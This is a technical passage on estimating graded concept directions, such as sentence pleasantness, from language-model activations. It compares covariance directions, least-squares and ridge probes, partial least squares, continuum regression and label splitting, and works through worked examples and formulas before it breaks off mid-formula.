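# Recovering graded concept directions from continuous labels in neural network activations

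## Directions, probes and graded labels

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal space that researchers take to represent some property of the input, such as the presence of stripes in a photograph or the pleasantness of a sentence. Researchers use concept directions to read what information a network carries, and to change what the network does by adding or removing some of that information. Much of the best-known work treats a property as either present or absent. But many properties come in degrees, and many of these already have numerical labels, such as ratings of words, years of birth, or the measured area of cell nuclei. Several statistical methods can use such labels to find a direction. They don't always find the same one, and the best choice depends on how the direction will be used.

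### Activations and projections

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at every layer, so a researcher has to choose a layer and then either choose a token or average over tokens. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the last token of each text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all tokens from the fiftieth onward, since the emotional content of a story should be apparent by then. An activation in Llama 2 13B, one of the models that Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties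 in Language Models*, has 5,120 numbers, which makes it a point in a space with 5,120 axes.

The running example is a set of 1,000 English sentences that volunteers have rated for pleasantness, which psychologists call valence, from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). Each sentence's score, s, is its average rating. A researcher runs each sentence through a language model and saves the activation h at one layer and at the final token. The methods use only the resulting 1,000 pairs (h, s).

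Projecting an activation h onto a direction w of length one gives a single number, the activation's position along w relative to the average. This number is (h − μ)·w, where μ is the mean activation. The formula subtracts μ from h, multiplies each coordinate of the difference by the matching coordinate of w, and adds the products. Sun and colleagues projected the activations of 44,728 English words onto a valence direction in Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with human ratings of the same words. At the best layer the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

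Some directions can be found without scores. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Sometimes a principal component matches a property of interest. Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first principal component of those vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasure, over the 45 emotions that had ratings. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and got 0.72. But those vectors were built to differ in emotion. Among 1,000 ordinary sentences, the largest variation might well follow topic or length, because the calculation doesn't use pleasantness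 ratings.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a label from a network's activations without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term and used probes to study what each layer contributes. In its experiments, the classes became easier to separate with a linear boundary at each successive layer.

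A linear probe predicts the score from an activation h as a + w·h. Least squares picks the number a and the vector w that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. A logistic probe is for yes-or-no labels and feeds a + w·h into the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to get a probability. Using it on the rated sentences requires a cutoff, such as counting every rating above 5 as pleasant. Both probes yield a vector w with one coordinate per coordinate of the activation. In general, w is a filter, the direction whose projection predicts best. It can differ a good deal from the pattern, the direction along which activations change with the score, so w is not necessarily the concept direction.

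With 5,120 coordinates and 1,000 sentences, least squares can usually reproduce any list of scores exactly, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise long vectors w (ridge regression) or use more constrained methods. Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the low-rated sentences from that of the high-rated ones. Partial least squares (PLS) predicts the score from a few components, each chosen for the largest possible covariance with the part of the score that earlier components left unexplained. Its first weight vector is the list of covariances between each coordinate and the score (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026, *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*).

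Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Later layers compute with the altered activations, so the output may change. Activation vectors are much longer in some models than in others, so steering strength needs a unit that scales with their length. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), which gets its valence direction from a difference of means, defines such a unit, called a "dose". R is the typical length (root mean square) of activations on neutral text, and ρ is the largest fraction of R that can be added while the model still writes coherently and with a detectable shift in tone. A dose d adds d·ρ·R times the unit vector along the direction, so doses of 1 and −1 add vectors of equal length in opposite directions.

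### Proportional encoding

All of these methods are easiest to understand under one simple model of how activations depend on the score:

h = m + s·v + e

Here m is a constant vector, v is the concept direction, and e is noise. The vector v is the change in the activation per rating point, so a sentence rated 7 lies, on average, 2v away from a sentence rated 5. The noise is whatever the network computes about the sentence other than its pleasantness, such as its subject, grammar and language. This model is called proportional encoding, and it rests on three assumptions that can fail separately.

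One assumption is that pleasantness moves every activation along the same direction v, whether a sentence is about food or funerals and whether it falls at the bottom or top of the scale. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, regard this as reasonable for smaller models but doubtful for large ones, which tend to represent many factors in overlapping directions. Activations can also follow a curve as pleasantness changes, although Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found only modest curvature for emotions, and a linear approximation still worked well.

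**Equal steps.** Going from 2 to 3 moves the activation exactly as far as going from 7 to 8. This is as much an assumption about the rating scale as about the network. Replace the ratings by their ranks, or by their logarithms, and a network that satisfied the equation before will generally stop satisfying it. With some quantities hardly anyone would expect equal steps in the raw numbers: ten thousand extra inhabitants make a different place of a village, and no difference to Tokyo. Heinzerling and Inui define a weaker property, monotonic representation, which keeps the single direction and requires only that the order of activations along it match the order of the values. (Read literally, their definition has no noise term either. They test it by steering, where the experimenter controls everything except the amount added.)

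The noise must have the same average at every score, though it may be large and may be larger in some directions than in others. A careless choice of sentences can break this condition. Suppose that the more pleasant sentences in the collection also tend to be longer, by b words per rating point, and that each extra word shifts the activation by a vector u. Up to a constant, the average activation at score s is then s·(v + b·u). It still moves along a straight line in equal steps, but the line points along v + b·u instead of v, and more data from the same collection won't reveal the error.

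A common precaution is to find the leading principal components of activations for emotionally neutral text and remove them from the estimated direction. Berg and Kaiser remove ten components, while Sofroniew and colleagues remove enough to explain half the variance in the neutral activations. This should help if sentence length is among the things that vary most in neutral text, but it also removes any part of v that lies along those components.

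### Three things that "recovering the direction" can mean

Someone who reports recovering a pleasantness direction may mean that it predicts ratings, that it points the same way as v, or that shifting the model's activations along it makes the output more or less pleasant. Each claim has its own measure, and success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

The usual measure of prediction is R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)², where s is the actual score, ŝ is the predicted score and s̄ is the average score. Perfect predictions give 1, guessing the average every time gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. Since a probe can memorise its training sentences, the relevant figure is the R² on sentences held out from fitting. For example, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki predicted emotional ratings of English, Polish and Spanish words with three-component PLS, and their cross-validated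 R² ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

Their inputs were static word vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence, and even these simple inputs did well. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that averages of static word vectors also reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded from text, including on new topics and in stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Much of a sentence's pleasantness comes from its vocabulary, and a probe can pick this up from nearly any representation that preserves the words. A high R² is therefore weak evidence about what the model itself has computed.

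The cosine between the estimate v̂ and the true direction v measures how accurately the direction was recovered. It is v̂·v divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random vectors with 5,120 coordinates typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.01, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the estimate is still about 73 degrees away from the true direction.

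Nobody knows v in a trained network, so researchers simulate data with a direction they planted themselves. One of Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's simulations had two planted directions. They fitted a two-component PLS model and rotated the components to make them easier to interpret, but the second component did not recover the second planted direction (the absolute cosine was between 0.04 and 0.29). That component was still useful for prediction. Its projections correlated with the score at 0.19 to 0.35, and it passed their significance test in at least 80% of runs.

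In real models, one can at least compare two estimates. Sun and colleagues fitted one valence direction to human ratings of emotion words and another to the model's own ratings, and the cosine between them exceeded 0.90 at every layer. This suggests that the choice of rater matters little, but it is weaker evidence that either estimate is close to v, because two estimates from the same texts can share the same error.

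Steering experiments test whether the output changes gradually and in the right order as the amount added grows. Heinzerling and Inui use the Spearman correlation between the amount added and the number in the model's answer, which depends only on the two rankings and not on the size of the jumps. Sun and colleagues had a separate model rate the generated text from 1 to 5 for valence; at full strength, steering raised the rating by 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by 0.73 in the other. Any large enough addition will disturb a model somehow, so steering results need to be compared with those from random directions of the same length, as Berg and Kaiser do.

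Even with that control, steering does not establish the direction of v. A vector at 60 degrees to v still has half its length along v and may steer well. Conversely, v itself may have no effect if the later layers do not use it. Labroo and colleagues, who study automatic graders of spoken English, distinguish information that the activations contain from information that affects the output, because a grader whose activations reveal a speaker's first language is biased only if that information also changes the mark.

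### Where the methods come from

PLS became established in chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement. A chemist may want to predict a property of a fuel from how much light it absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths, where neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information. One gasoline data set that Lenartowicz and Plisiecki reuse has 60 samples and 401 wavelengths. Wold, Sjöström and Eriksson (2001), in *PLS-regression*, recommend the method for this kind of data, with many noisy and strongly correlated variables. Activation data are similar because they have more coordinates than labelled examples, and the coordinates are strongly correlated.

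*From distributional semantics to feature norms* (Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark, 2015) applied PLS to word vectors. The labels came from a survey in which people listed properties of everyday things; 19 participants wrote that a shrimp is edible. The best version, with 50 components fitted on 400 concepts, placed the right concept among the 20 nearest to its prediction for half of the 138 test concepts, compared with 3.7% for random ranking. These numeric labels count how many people thought of a property, which is not quite the degree to which a thing has it, since nobody listed teeth for the cat. *Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) later used a small neural network to predict properties of new words and beat the PLS mapping by a few percentage points.

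Work on network internals started from binary labels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. To test whether stripes matter to the network's zebra output, they computed how fast that output rises as the activation starts to move along the vector, which amounts to steering by a vanishingly small amount. Random pictures produce a vector too, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results.

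Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size and texture of cell nuclei, which are easier to describe with measurements than as present or absent. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) therefore replaced the classifier with a least-squares regression of each measurement on the activations. They fitted the regression on 300 patches of breast tissue and kept the derivative test. They used R² to check whether the network had learned the concept. For the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, R² averaged close to zero and varied widely between reruns, and they concluded that the resulting vector might be no better than a random direction.

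Researchers still use both graded and binary labels. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score how well each image matches each of about 20,000 English words, then fit a ridge regression to each word's scores. Labroo and colleagues convert examiners' marks from 0 to 6 into binary labels using thresholds such as 4.0. At that threshold, speakers with marks of 4 and 6 get the same label, while a speaker with a 3.9 gets the opposite one.

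## What each method computes from the same activations

Most of these methods use labels in the same way, whether graded or binary. Each starts from the covariances between the activation coordinates and the score, and they differ in what they do with those covariances. Under proportional encoding, we can work out which direction each method would find with unlimited data. Some would find the concept direction v, while others would find a different direction and predict the score better as a result.

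Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entry in row j and column k is the covariance between coordinates j and k, with the variances on the diagonal. N is the same matrix for the noise e alone, and σ² is the variance of the score. Because the score and the noise are uncorrelated, Σ = σ²·vvᵀ + N, where vvᵀ is the matrix with entries v_j·v_k.

### The covariance direction

Let c be the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the score. Substituting the equation for h gives

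c = Cov(m + s·v + e, s) = σ²·v

The constant m drops out because it doesn't vary, and e drops out because its average is the same at every score. So c points exactly along v, whatever the size and shape of the noise. (With 1,000 sentences instead of unlimited data, c also picks up sampling error, and there the size of the noise does matter.)

We can also compute v by regressing each of the 5,120 coordinates separately on the rating, with the rating as the input and the coordinate as the output. The slope for coordinate j is c_j/σ², which equals v_j.

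Statisticians call this inverse regression because it predicts the data from the label. Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, points out that a least-squares fit of this kind yields the first PLS direction. Taddy started from an index of political slant by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, who counted how often each of 529 members of the US Congress used each of 1,000 phrases. Each member's graded label was George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that member's constituency. The index sums a speaker's phrase frequencies, each weighted by the phrase's correlation with the vote share. Taddy shows that this amounts to PLS with one component.

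The first PLS weight vector is the unit vector w whose projection w·h has the largest covariance with the score. That covariance equals w·c, which is largest when w points in the same direction as c.

### Least squares and ridge regression

A least-squares probe runs the regression in the other direction, from all the coordinates at once to the rating. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives Σw = c, and therefore

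w = Σ⁻¹c = σ²·Σ⁻¹v

The filter is multiplication by Σ⁻¹, which shrinks components along directions where activations vary a lot and stretches components along directions where they vary little. The probe therefore gives less weight to noisy directions, even where v has a large component along them.

Σ also contains the variation that the score itself produces, but this variation doesn't change the probe's direction. Multiplying Σ by N⁻¹v gives (1 + σ²·vᵀN⁻¹v)·v, a multiple of v, so Σ⁻¹v and N⁻¹v point the same way. Any difference in direction between the probe and v therefore comes from the noise. If film reviews and news reports share the same v but differ in their noise, they have the same pattern but, in general, different filters.

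The pattern and filter point in the same direction when v is an eigenvector of N. This holds for every v only if the noise has equal variance in every direction. Activations are far from meeting this condition because their coordinates are strongly correlated.

Ridge regression replaces Σ⁻¹c with (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, where λ is the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is least squares. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ, the inverse approaches division by λ, and the direction approaches that of c. Researchers usually choose λ to improve prediction, but a larger λ also moves the probe towards the pattern.

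Whether a ridge penalty is heavy depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, build a ridge-type family of directions for binary labels and measure λ in units of the average within-class variance per coordinate. That unit is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A raw penalty of λ = 1 would therefore move the direction most of the way to the pattern in Llama but barely change it in Gemma.

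### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates. Each extra rating point raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second alone, so v = (1, 0), and the ratings have variance 1. Something else about the sentences, say their length, tends to push both coordinates up or down together. The noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and covariance 0.8 between them:

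N = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]],  Σ = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]],  c = (1, 0)

The covariance direction is exactly v. Projecting onto it gives the first coordinate, but half of that coordinate's variance is noise, so the best linear prediction from it has an R² of 0.50.

Least squares gives w = (0.74, −0.59), which points along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees from v. On its own, the second coordinate carries no information about pleasantness, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the pleasantness unchanged and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, so R² becomes 1/1.36, or about 0.74.

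The second coordinate doesn't change as sentences become more pleasant, but someone who read the probe's weights as showing where the network represents pleasantness would conclude that it falls. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The direction becomes (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from v and has an R² of 0.66.

### Binary labels and logistic regression

Now let the label be 1 for pleasant sentences and 0 for the rest, with a share π of ones. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean activations of the two groups. Working out the covariance gives

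c = π(1 − π)·(μ₁ − μ₀)

For a binary label, the covariance direction is the difference of means, and one-component PLS on unscaled activations returns the same direction. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds in any sample, for any balance between the groups, and whether or not proportional encoding is true.

The claim that the difference of means points along v relies on proportional encoding. If a researcher makes the binary label by cutting the ratings at 5, the mean activation of each group is m, plus the group's mean rating times v, plus the mean noise, which is the same in both groups. Subtracting one mean from the other leaves v times the gap between the mean ratings. Cutting the ratings therefore doesn't bias the direction, but it discards information and makes the estimate noisier.

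*Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) notes that least squares on a binary label gives the Fisher discriminant, the classical direction for separating two groups. This direction is Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ_W is the average within-group covariance matrix. It is the same direction as Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) because, as with N above, Σ and Σ_W differ only by variation along the difference of means.

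Logistic regression has no such formula, but it sometimes gives the filter too. If the activations in each group are Gaussian and both groups have the same covariance matrix, the log-odds of the label are exactly a constant plus w·h, where w is the Fisher discriminant. A logistic probe fits a function of this form.

Ratings cut at 5 don't meet this condition, because the upper half of a Gaussian population is not Gaussian. The conclusion still holds if activations and ratings are jointly Gaussian. The least-squares projection w·h then contains all the information in the activations about the rating, including whether it exceeds 5. For any other direction b, the average of b·h among sentences with the same w·h is a linear function of w·h, and the variation around that average is unrelated to the label. Replacing b·h with that average can only lower the expected logistic loss, because the loss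 is convex. So the best logistic probe is a multiple of w. In the two-coordinate example with Gaussian ratings and noise, it would be 39 degrees from v, the same as the least-squares direction.

These arguments assume unlimited data, and a trained probe may behave differently. With more coordinates than sentences, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a logistic probe then tends, as its penalty shrinks, towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the groups. The estimated Σ_W also has no inverse, so the Fisher discriminant can't be computed directly. As λ goes to zero, the limit of Sadeghi and Becker's ridge family is the part of the difference of means that lies outside all the within-group variation in the sample. Training sentences in the same group don't differ at all along that direction,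 but this tells us little about the population.

### Turning a filter into a pattern

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove the wrong tissue, because a classifier may put large weights on places unrelated to the function in question. In the paper's simplest case, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records the heartbeat alone. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are equally large. In another case, the best weight on the uninformative channel is twice the weight on the informative one. The uninformative channel correlates with the label at only 0.04,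 but using it raises the prediction's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

They distinguish forward models, which describe how a signal shows up in the measurements, from backward models, which recover the signal from the measurements. Patterns belong to forward models and filters to backward models. They also prove that every linear readout w·h has exactly one corresponding pattern, which is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each coordinate with the readout. Applied to the least-squares probe in the example, the formula gives

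Σ·(1, −0.8) = (1.36, 0)

which points along v again.

However, the formula returns the pattern of the readout, which is only an estimate of the score. For the ridge probe with λ = 1, it gives Σ·(1, −0.4) = (1.68, 0.4), which is 13 degrees from v. The second coordinate appears in the pattern because the probe's output still contains some of the noise that moves that coordinate. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in a readout has this effect. With least squares, the formula recovers c exactly, since ΣΣ⁻¹c = c, but the probe is unnecessary because anyone who has the scores can compute c directly.

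A test of the distinction used 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% a distractor that partly overlapped the signal in space, and 30% random noise. Each method's score was the correlation between the weights or pattern it produced and the planted signal pattern. The covariance between channel and label, and all the patterns computed from logistic probes, scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The probes' own weights scored 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours zero weights, and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. It makes sense that the ridge probe scored highest of the three, since a ridge penalty pulls the weights towards the covariance direction. All three probes put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Their weights also varied much more between data sets than the patterns did, because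 they depend on the noise, which changed each time.

The true answer is rarely known for real recordings, but physics allows a partial check, because electrical activity from a single small source in the brain spreads across the scalp in a smooth, predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of resting brain rhythms from 59 electrodes and tested how well one such source could explain each component's pattern and filter. The correlation with the best-fitting source was at least 0.96 for the patterns and between 0.27 and 0.56 for the filters. Language models have no equally well-understood process to check against, so the argument for the pattern there depends on algebra and simulations.

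### Partial least squares, step by step

With one component, PLS stops at the covariance direction. Adding components takes it away from there. Starting from activations and ratings with their averages subtracted, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the covariance of each activation coordinate with the rating, and scale the list to length one. This is the weight vector w₁.
2. Project every activation onto w₁, which gives one number per sentence, t₁. PLS manuals call these numbers "scores", but they come from the activations and are different from the ratings.
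3. Regress each activation coordinate on t₁. The slopes make up the loading vector, p₁ = Σw₁/(w₁ᵀΣw₁).
4. Regress the rating on t₁, and call the slope q₁.
5. Subtract t₁·p₁ from each activation and q₁·t₁ from each rating. This step is called deflation. Go back to the start with what is left.

In the two-coordinate example, w₁ = (1, 0), so t₁ is the first coordinate, h₁. Because the two coordinates share noise, the second tends to rise by 0.4 when the first rises by 1, so the loading is p₁ = (1, 0.4). The slope q₁ is 0.5. Deflation sets the first coordinate to zero and turns the second into h₂ − 0.4·h₁, whose covariance with the rating is −0.4.

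The second weight vector is therefore (0, −1). It gives t₂ = 0.4·h₁ − h₂, with a slope q₂ of 0.59. Adding the two contributions, the predicted rating is

0.5·h₁ + 0.59·(0.4·h₁ − h₂) = 0.74·h₁ − 0.59·h₂

which is the least-squares probe. R² has risen from 0.50 to 0.74, and the vector of coefficients has turned from v to 39 degrees away from it.

The same drift happens with any number of coordinates. The first loading is proportional to Σc, so after one deflation the new covariances are a mixture of c and Σc. The next round brings in Σ²c, and so on. With K components, PLS finds the best least-squares prediction that uses only combinations of c, Σc, …, Σᴷ⁻¹c, which form a Krylov subspace. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) shows that the result is the point in this subspace closest to the full least-squares solution, where distance measures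 how much the two sets of predictions differ. Each added component enlarges the subspace until it contains the filter.

How soon that happens depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise were equal in all directions, one component would be enough. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki add that a single linear relation between activations and score can need several components when the coordinates are correlated, so later components may improve prediction without corresponding to separate causes. This happens in the example, where only one property moves the activations in proportion to the rating and the second component cancels noise.

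Adding components therefore works much like lowering a ridge penalty. A researcher who chooses the number of components by testing predictions on held-out sentences will usually end up with more than one, and the coefficients from that fit estimate something closer to the filter. The first weight vector is still the one to use for the pattern, whatever number of components predicts best.

### Weights, loadings and standardised coordinates

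PLS software returns several vectors for each fit, and it is easy to take the wrong one. In the example, the first weight vector is v, and the second is perpendicular to v. The first loading is 22 degrees from v, and the coefficient vector is 39 degrees from v on the opposite side, so the two are about 60 degrees apart.

The loading is the pattern of the component t₁, which contains noise as well as pleasantness. It is the easiest vector to mistake for the pattern of pleasantness, because it also comes from regressing the activations on a variable. The formula from Haufe and colleagues gives the same vector: Σ·(1, 0) = (2, 0.8). The second weight vector is also easy to misread, because it applies to deflated activations. On the original activations, the weights for the same component are (0.4, −1).

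Standardising causes a different kind of error. By default, the PLS routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the covariances become correlations, up to a common factor. In the example this makes no difference to the first weight vector, because v lies along one axis. Suppose instead that v = (1, 1), that the ratings again have variance 1, and that the noise is uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The standardised covariances are then (0.71, 0.32), a direction 21 degrees from v. Converting coefficients back to the original units divides by the standard deviation a second time, giving (0.5, 0.1), which is 34 degrees off. Least squares is 39 degrees off. Standardising gives less weight to noisy coordinates, one at a time, which is a large part of what the filter does.

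For a single component, turning standardising off or multiplying the first weight vector by the standard deviations recovers c. With more components, turning it off from the start is simpler, because the later steps also use the standardised coordinates.

In the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, correlations recovered the planted pattern less well than covariances (0.87, against at least 0.96). The correlations were close to zero in the corner where the distractor overlapped the signal, although the signal was just as strong there as elsewhere. Correlations can be preferable, according to the same paper, when a recording contains a very large artefact that happens to be slightly related to the label. Covariances then highlight the artefact, whereas correlations favour the channels most closely tied to the label. Such an artefact cannot occur under proportional encoding, but a real collection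 of sentences might contain one.

Patterns and filters respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we replace every activation h with Ah, for some invertible matrix A, a shift by v becomes a shift by Av, while a probe w has to become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to make the same predictions. The two rules agree when A is a rotation, but generally not when A rescales coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker need both rules to carry directions from one language model to another. They pass a steering direction through the map from the first model to the second, and a probe through the transpose of the map from the second model to the first.

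*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that many studies leave such assumptions unstated and change them between estimating a direction and using it. Its example is work by Arditi and colleagues, who use one difference of means in two ways. They add it to activations at full length, so its size matters. They also scale it to length one and remove the activations' component along it, which depends only on the line it spans.

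### Continuum regression

Least squares and one-component PLS look like rival methods, but they are two settings of the same one. Stone and Brooks (1990), in *Continuum Regression*, introduced a family that contains both of them, along with principal components. Its criterion is easiest to read in terms of two properties of a unit vector w: the squared correlation R²(w) between the projection and the score, and the variance V(w) of the projection. The method picks the w that maximises

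R²(w)·V(w)^γ

where γ sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0 only prediction matters, which gives least squares. As γ goes to infinity only variance matters, and the result is the first principal component. At γ = 1 the product R²·V equals (w·c)²/σ², so the best w is c, the covariance direction. *Functional continuum regression* (2019) writes the same criterion with a parameter α between 0 and 1, where γ = α/(1 − α), so that PLS sits at α = ½.

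The two-coordinate example shows the whole range:

| γ | Method | Direction | Angle from v | Variance along it | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least squares | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | | (1, −0.33) | 18° | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Covariance direction (one-component PLS) | (1, 0) | 0° | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | | (1, 0.22) | 13° | 2.29 | 0.42 |
| ∞ | First principal component | (1, 0.55) | 29° | 2.44 | 0.31 |

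The direction tilts away from the shared noise when γ is below 1 and toward it when γ is above 1. Variance rises steadily down the table and R² falls, but the angle passes through zero in the middle, so a researcher could not locate v from variance or R² alone.

Ridge regression belongs to the same family. For γ between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the criterion to zero gives the solution (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, where λ = γV/(1 − γ) and V is the variance along that solution. Sundberg noticed the connection in 1993, and *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* proves the corresponding result for binary labels, where the family starts at the Fisher discriminant and passes through the difference of means.

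The family was designed for prediction. Sundberg (2002) explains in the encyclopedia article *Continuum Regression* that when inputs are nearly collinear, it can be worth accepting some bias to reduce variance. Stone and Brooks proposed choosing the setting by cross-validation, or testing on held-out data. This is sensible for predicting ratings but doesn't help find v. With plenty of data, cross-validation in the example would choose γ = 0, the setting whose direction is furthest from v. Under proportional encoding, the right setting for finding v is γ = 1, which can't be identified by comparing predictions.

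### Removing and adding a direction

The difference between pattern and filter matters for editing activations. Suppose a researcher tries to delete pleasantness from the example activations by removing their component along one direction. Removing the component along v leaves only the second coordinate, which has no covariance with the rating, so no linear probe can predict the rating from it. Removing the component along the filter disables the probe that uses it, but a new probe trained on what remains still reaches an R² of 0.18.

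Removing the component along any unit vector d changes the covariances from c to c − (d·c)·d, which is zero only if d points along c. A more flexible edit, which uses the filter to estimate how much pleasantness is present and the pattern to subtract it, also brings the covariances to zero.

In steering, adding v to an activation moves it by the average difference between sentences one rating point apart. Adding a multiple of the filter also lowers the second coordinate, which making a sentence more pleasant would not do. These formulas describe activations at only one layer, so they give a limited account of steering.

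In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, but this does not make the effect of adding a steering vector predictable. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the later layers compute nonlinear functions of the altered total, so their own outputs also change, in ways the architecture does not guarantee. It adds that steering with vectors often works anyway, and suggests this may be because transformers easily learn functions that use additive changes. Proportional encoding therefore makes c the right estimate of the direction, but only steering experiments can show whether adding that direction is a good way to change the output.

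## How the labels affect the estimate

With unlimited data, the covariance direction points along v however noisy the activations are, even if the ratings are split into two groups. An estimate from 1,000 sentences still contains some noise, and the labels determine how much. If the ratings are correlated with something else that the activations represent, the estimate also has an error that more data won't remove.

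### The expected cosine

The covariance direction and the difference of means are both weighted sums of activations, Σ aᵢ·hᵢ, with weights that add up to zero. For the covariance direction the weight is aᵢ = sᵢ − s̄, so a sentence counts in proportion to its distance from the average rating. Difference of means gives every sentence in the high group the same positive weight and every sentence in the low group the same negative weight. Under proportional encoding the constant m cancels, which leaves

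Σ aᵢ·hᵢ = (Σ aᵢ·sᵢ)·v + Σ aᵢ·eᵢ

The first term points along v for any weights that are positively correlated with the ratings. The second term is leftover noise. Suppose that the noise has variance τ² in each of D coordinates and is independent between coordinates and between sentences. The leftover noise then has an expected squared length of D·τ²·Σ aᵢ², and when D is large it is nearly perpendicular to v. The cosine between the estimate and v is therefore about

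cos ≈ 1/√(1 + D/(n·η·r))

where n is the number of rated sentences, r = σ²|v|²/τ² is the variance that the score produces along v divided by the noise variance per coordinate, and η is the squared correlation between the weights and the scores. Using the scores themselves as weights gives η = 1. A lower η has the same effect as losing part of the sample: at η = 0.64, 1,000 sentences are worth 640.

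When D = 4,096, n = 1,000 and r = 10, using all the ratings gives an expected cosine of 0.84, an angle of 33 degrees. The angle is this large because the noise variance summed over all 4,096 coordinates is about 410 times the variance the score produces along v, even though the score's variance is ten times the noise variance in any one coordinate.

Real noise varies between coordinates. The formula still works roughly if we replace D·τ² with the total noise variance, but a few high-variance coordinates can then cause most of the error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used difference of means to separate language models' correct answers from wrong ones, and found that coordinates with very large values dominated the result. On GPT-2, the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised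 the figure to between 0.72 and 0.91, depending on the model. However, these figures measure how well the estimate predicts correctness, and standardising also turns the estimate away from v.

### Splitting the scores

If the ratings follow a normal distribution and a researcher splits them at the median, the upper half averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above the mean, and the lower half averages the same distance below it. The correlation between the two-valued label and the rating is therefore about 0.80, so η = 2/π, or about 0.64, and the expected cosine falls from 0.84 to 0.78.

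Psychologists have long known that splitting one of two normally distributed variables at its mean reduces the variance it explains in the other to 64% of its original value, as *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) showed. In one of the paper's examples, with a true correlation of 0.30, splitting the scores of 80 people reduced the chance of detecting the correlation to what unsplit scores from 50 people would have given.

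Cuts away from the mean lose more information. According to Cohen, a cut half a standard deviation from the mean keeps 58% of the information, and a cut one standard deviation away keeps 44%. A fixed threshold can easily fall that far from the mean. If the sentences in the running example average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, a cut at 5 keeps 44% of the information, and the expected cosine is 0.72.

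Another option is to drop the middle and compare the top fraction f of the ratings with the bottom fraction f. For normal scores,

η = 2·φ(z)²/f

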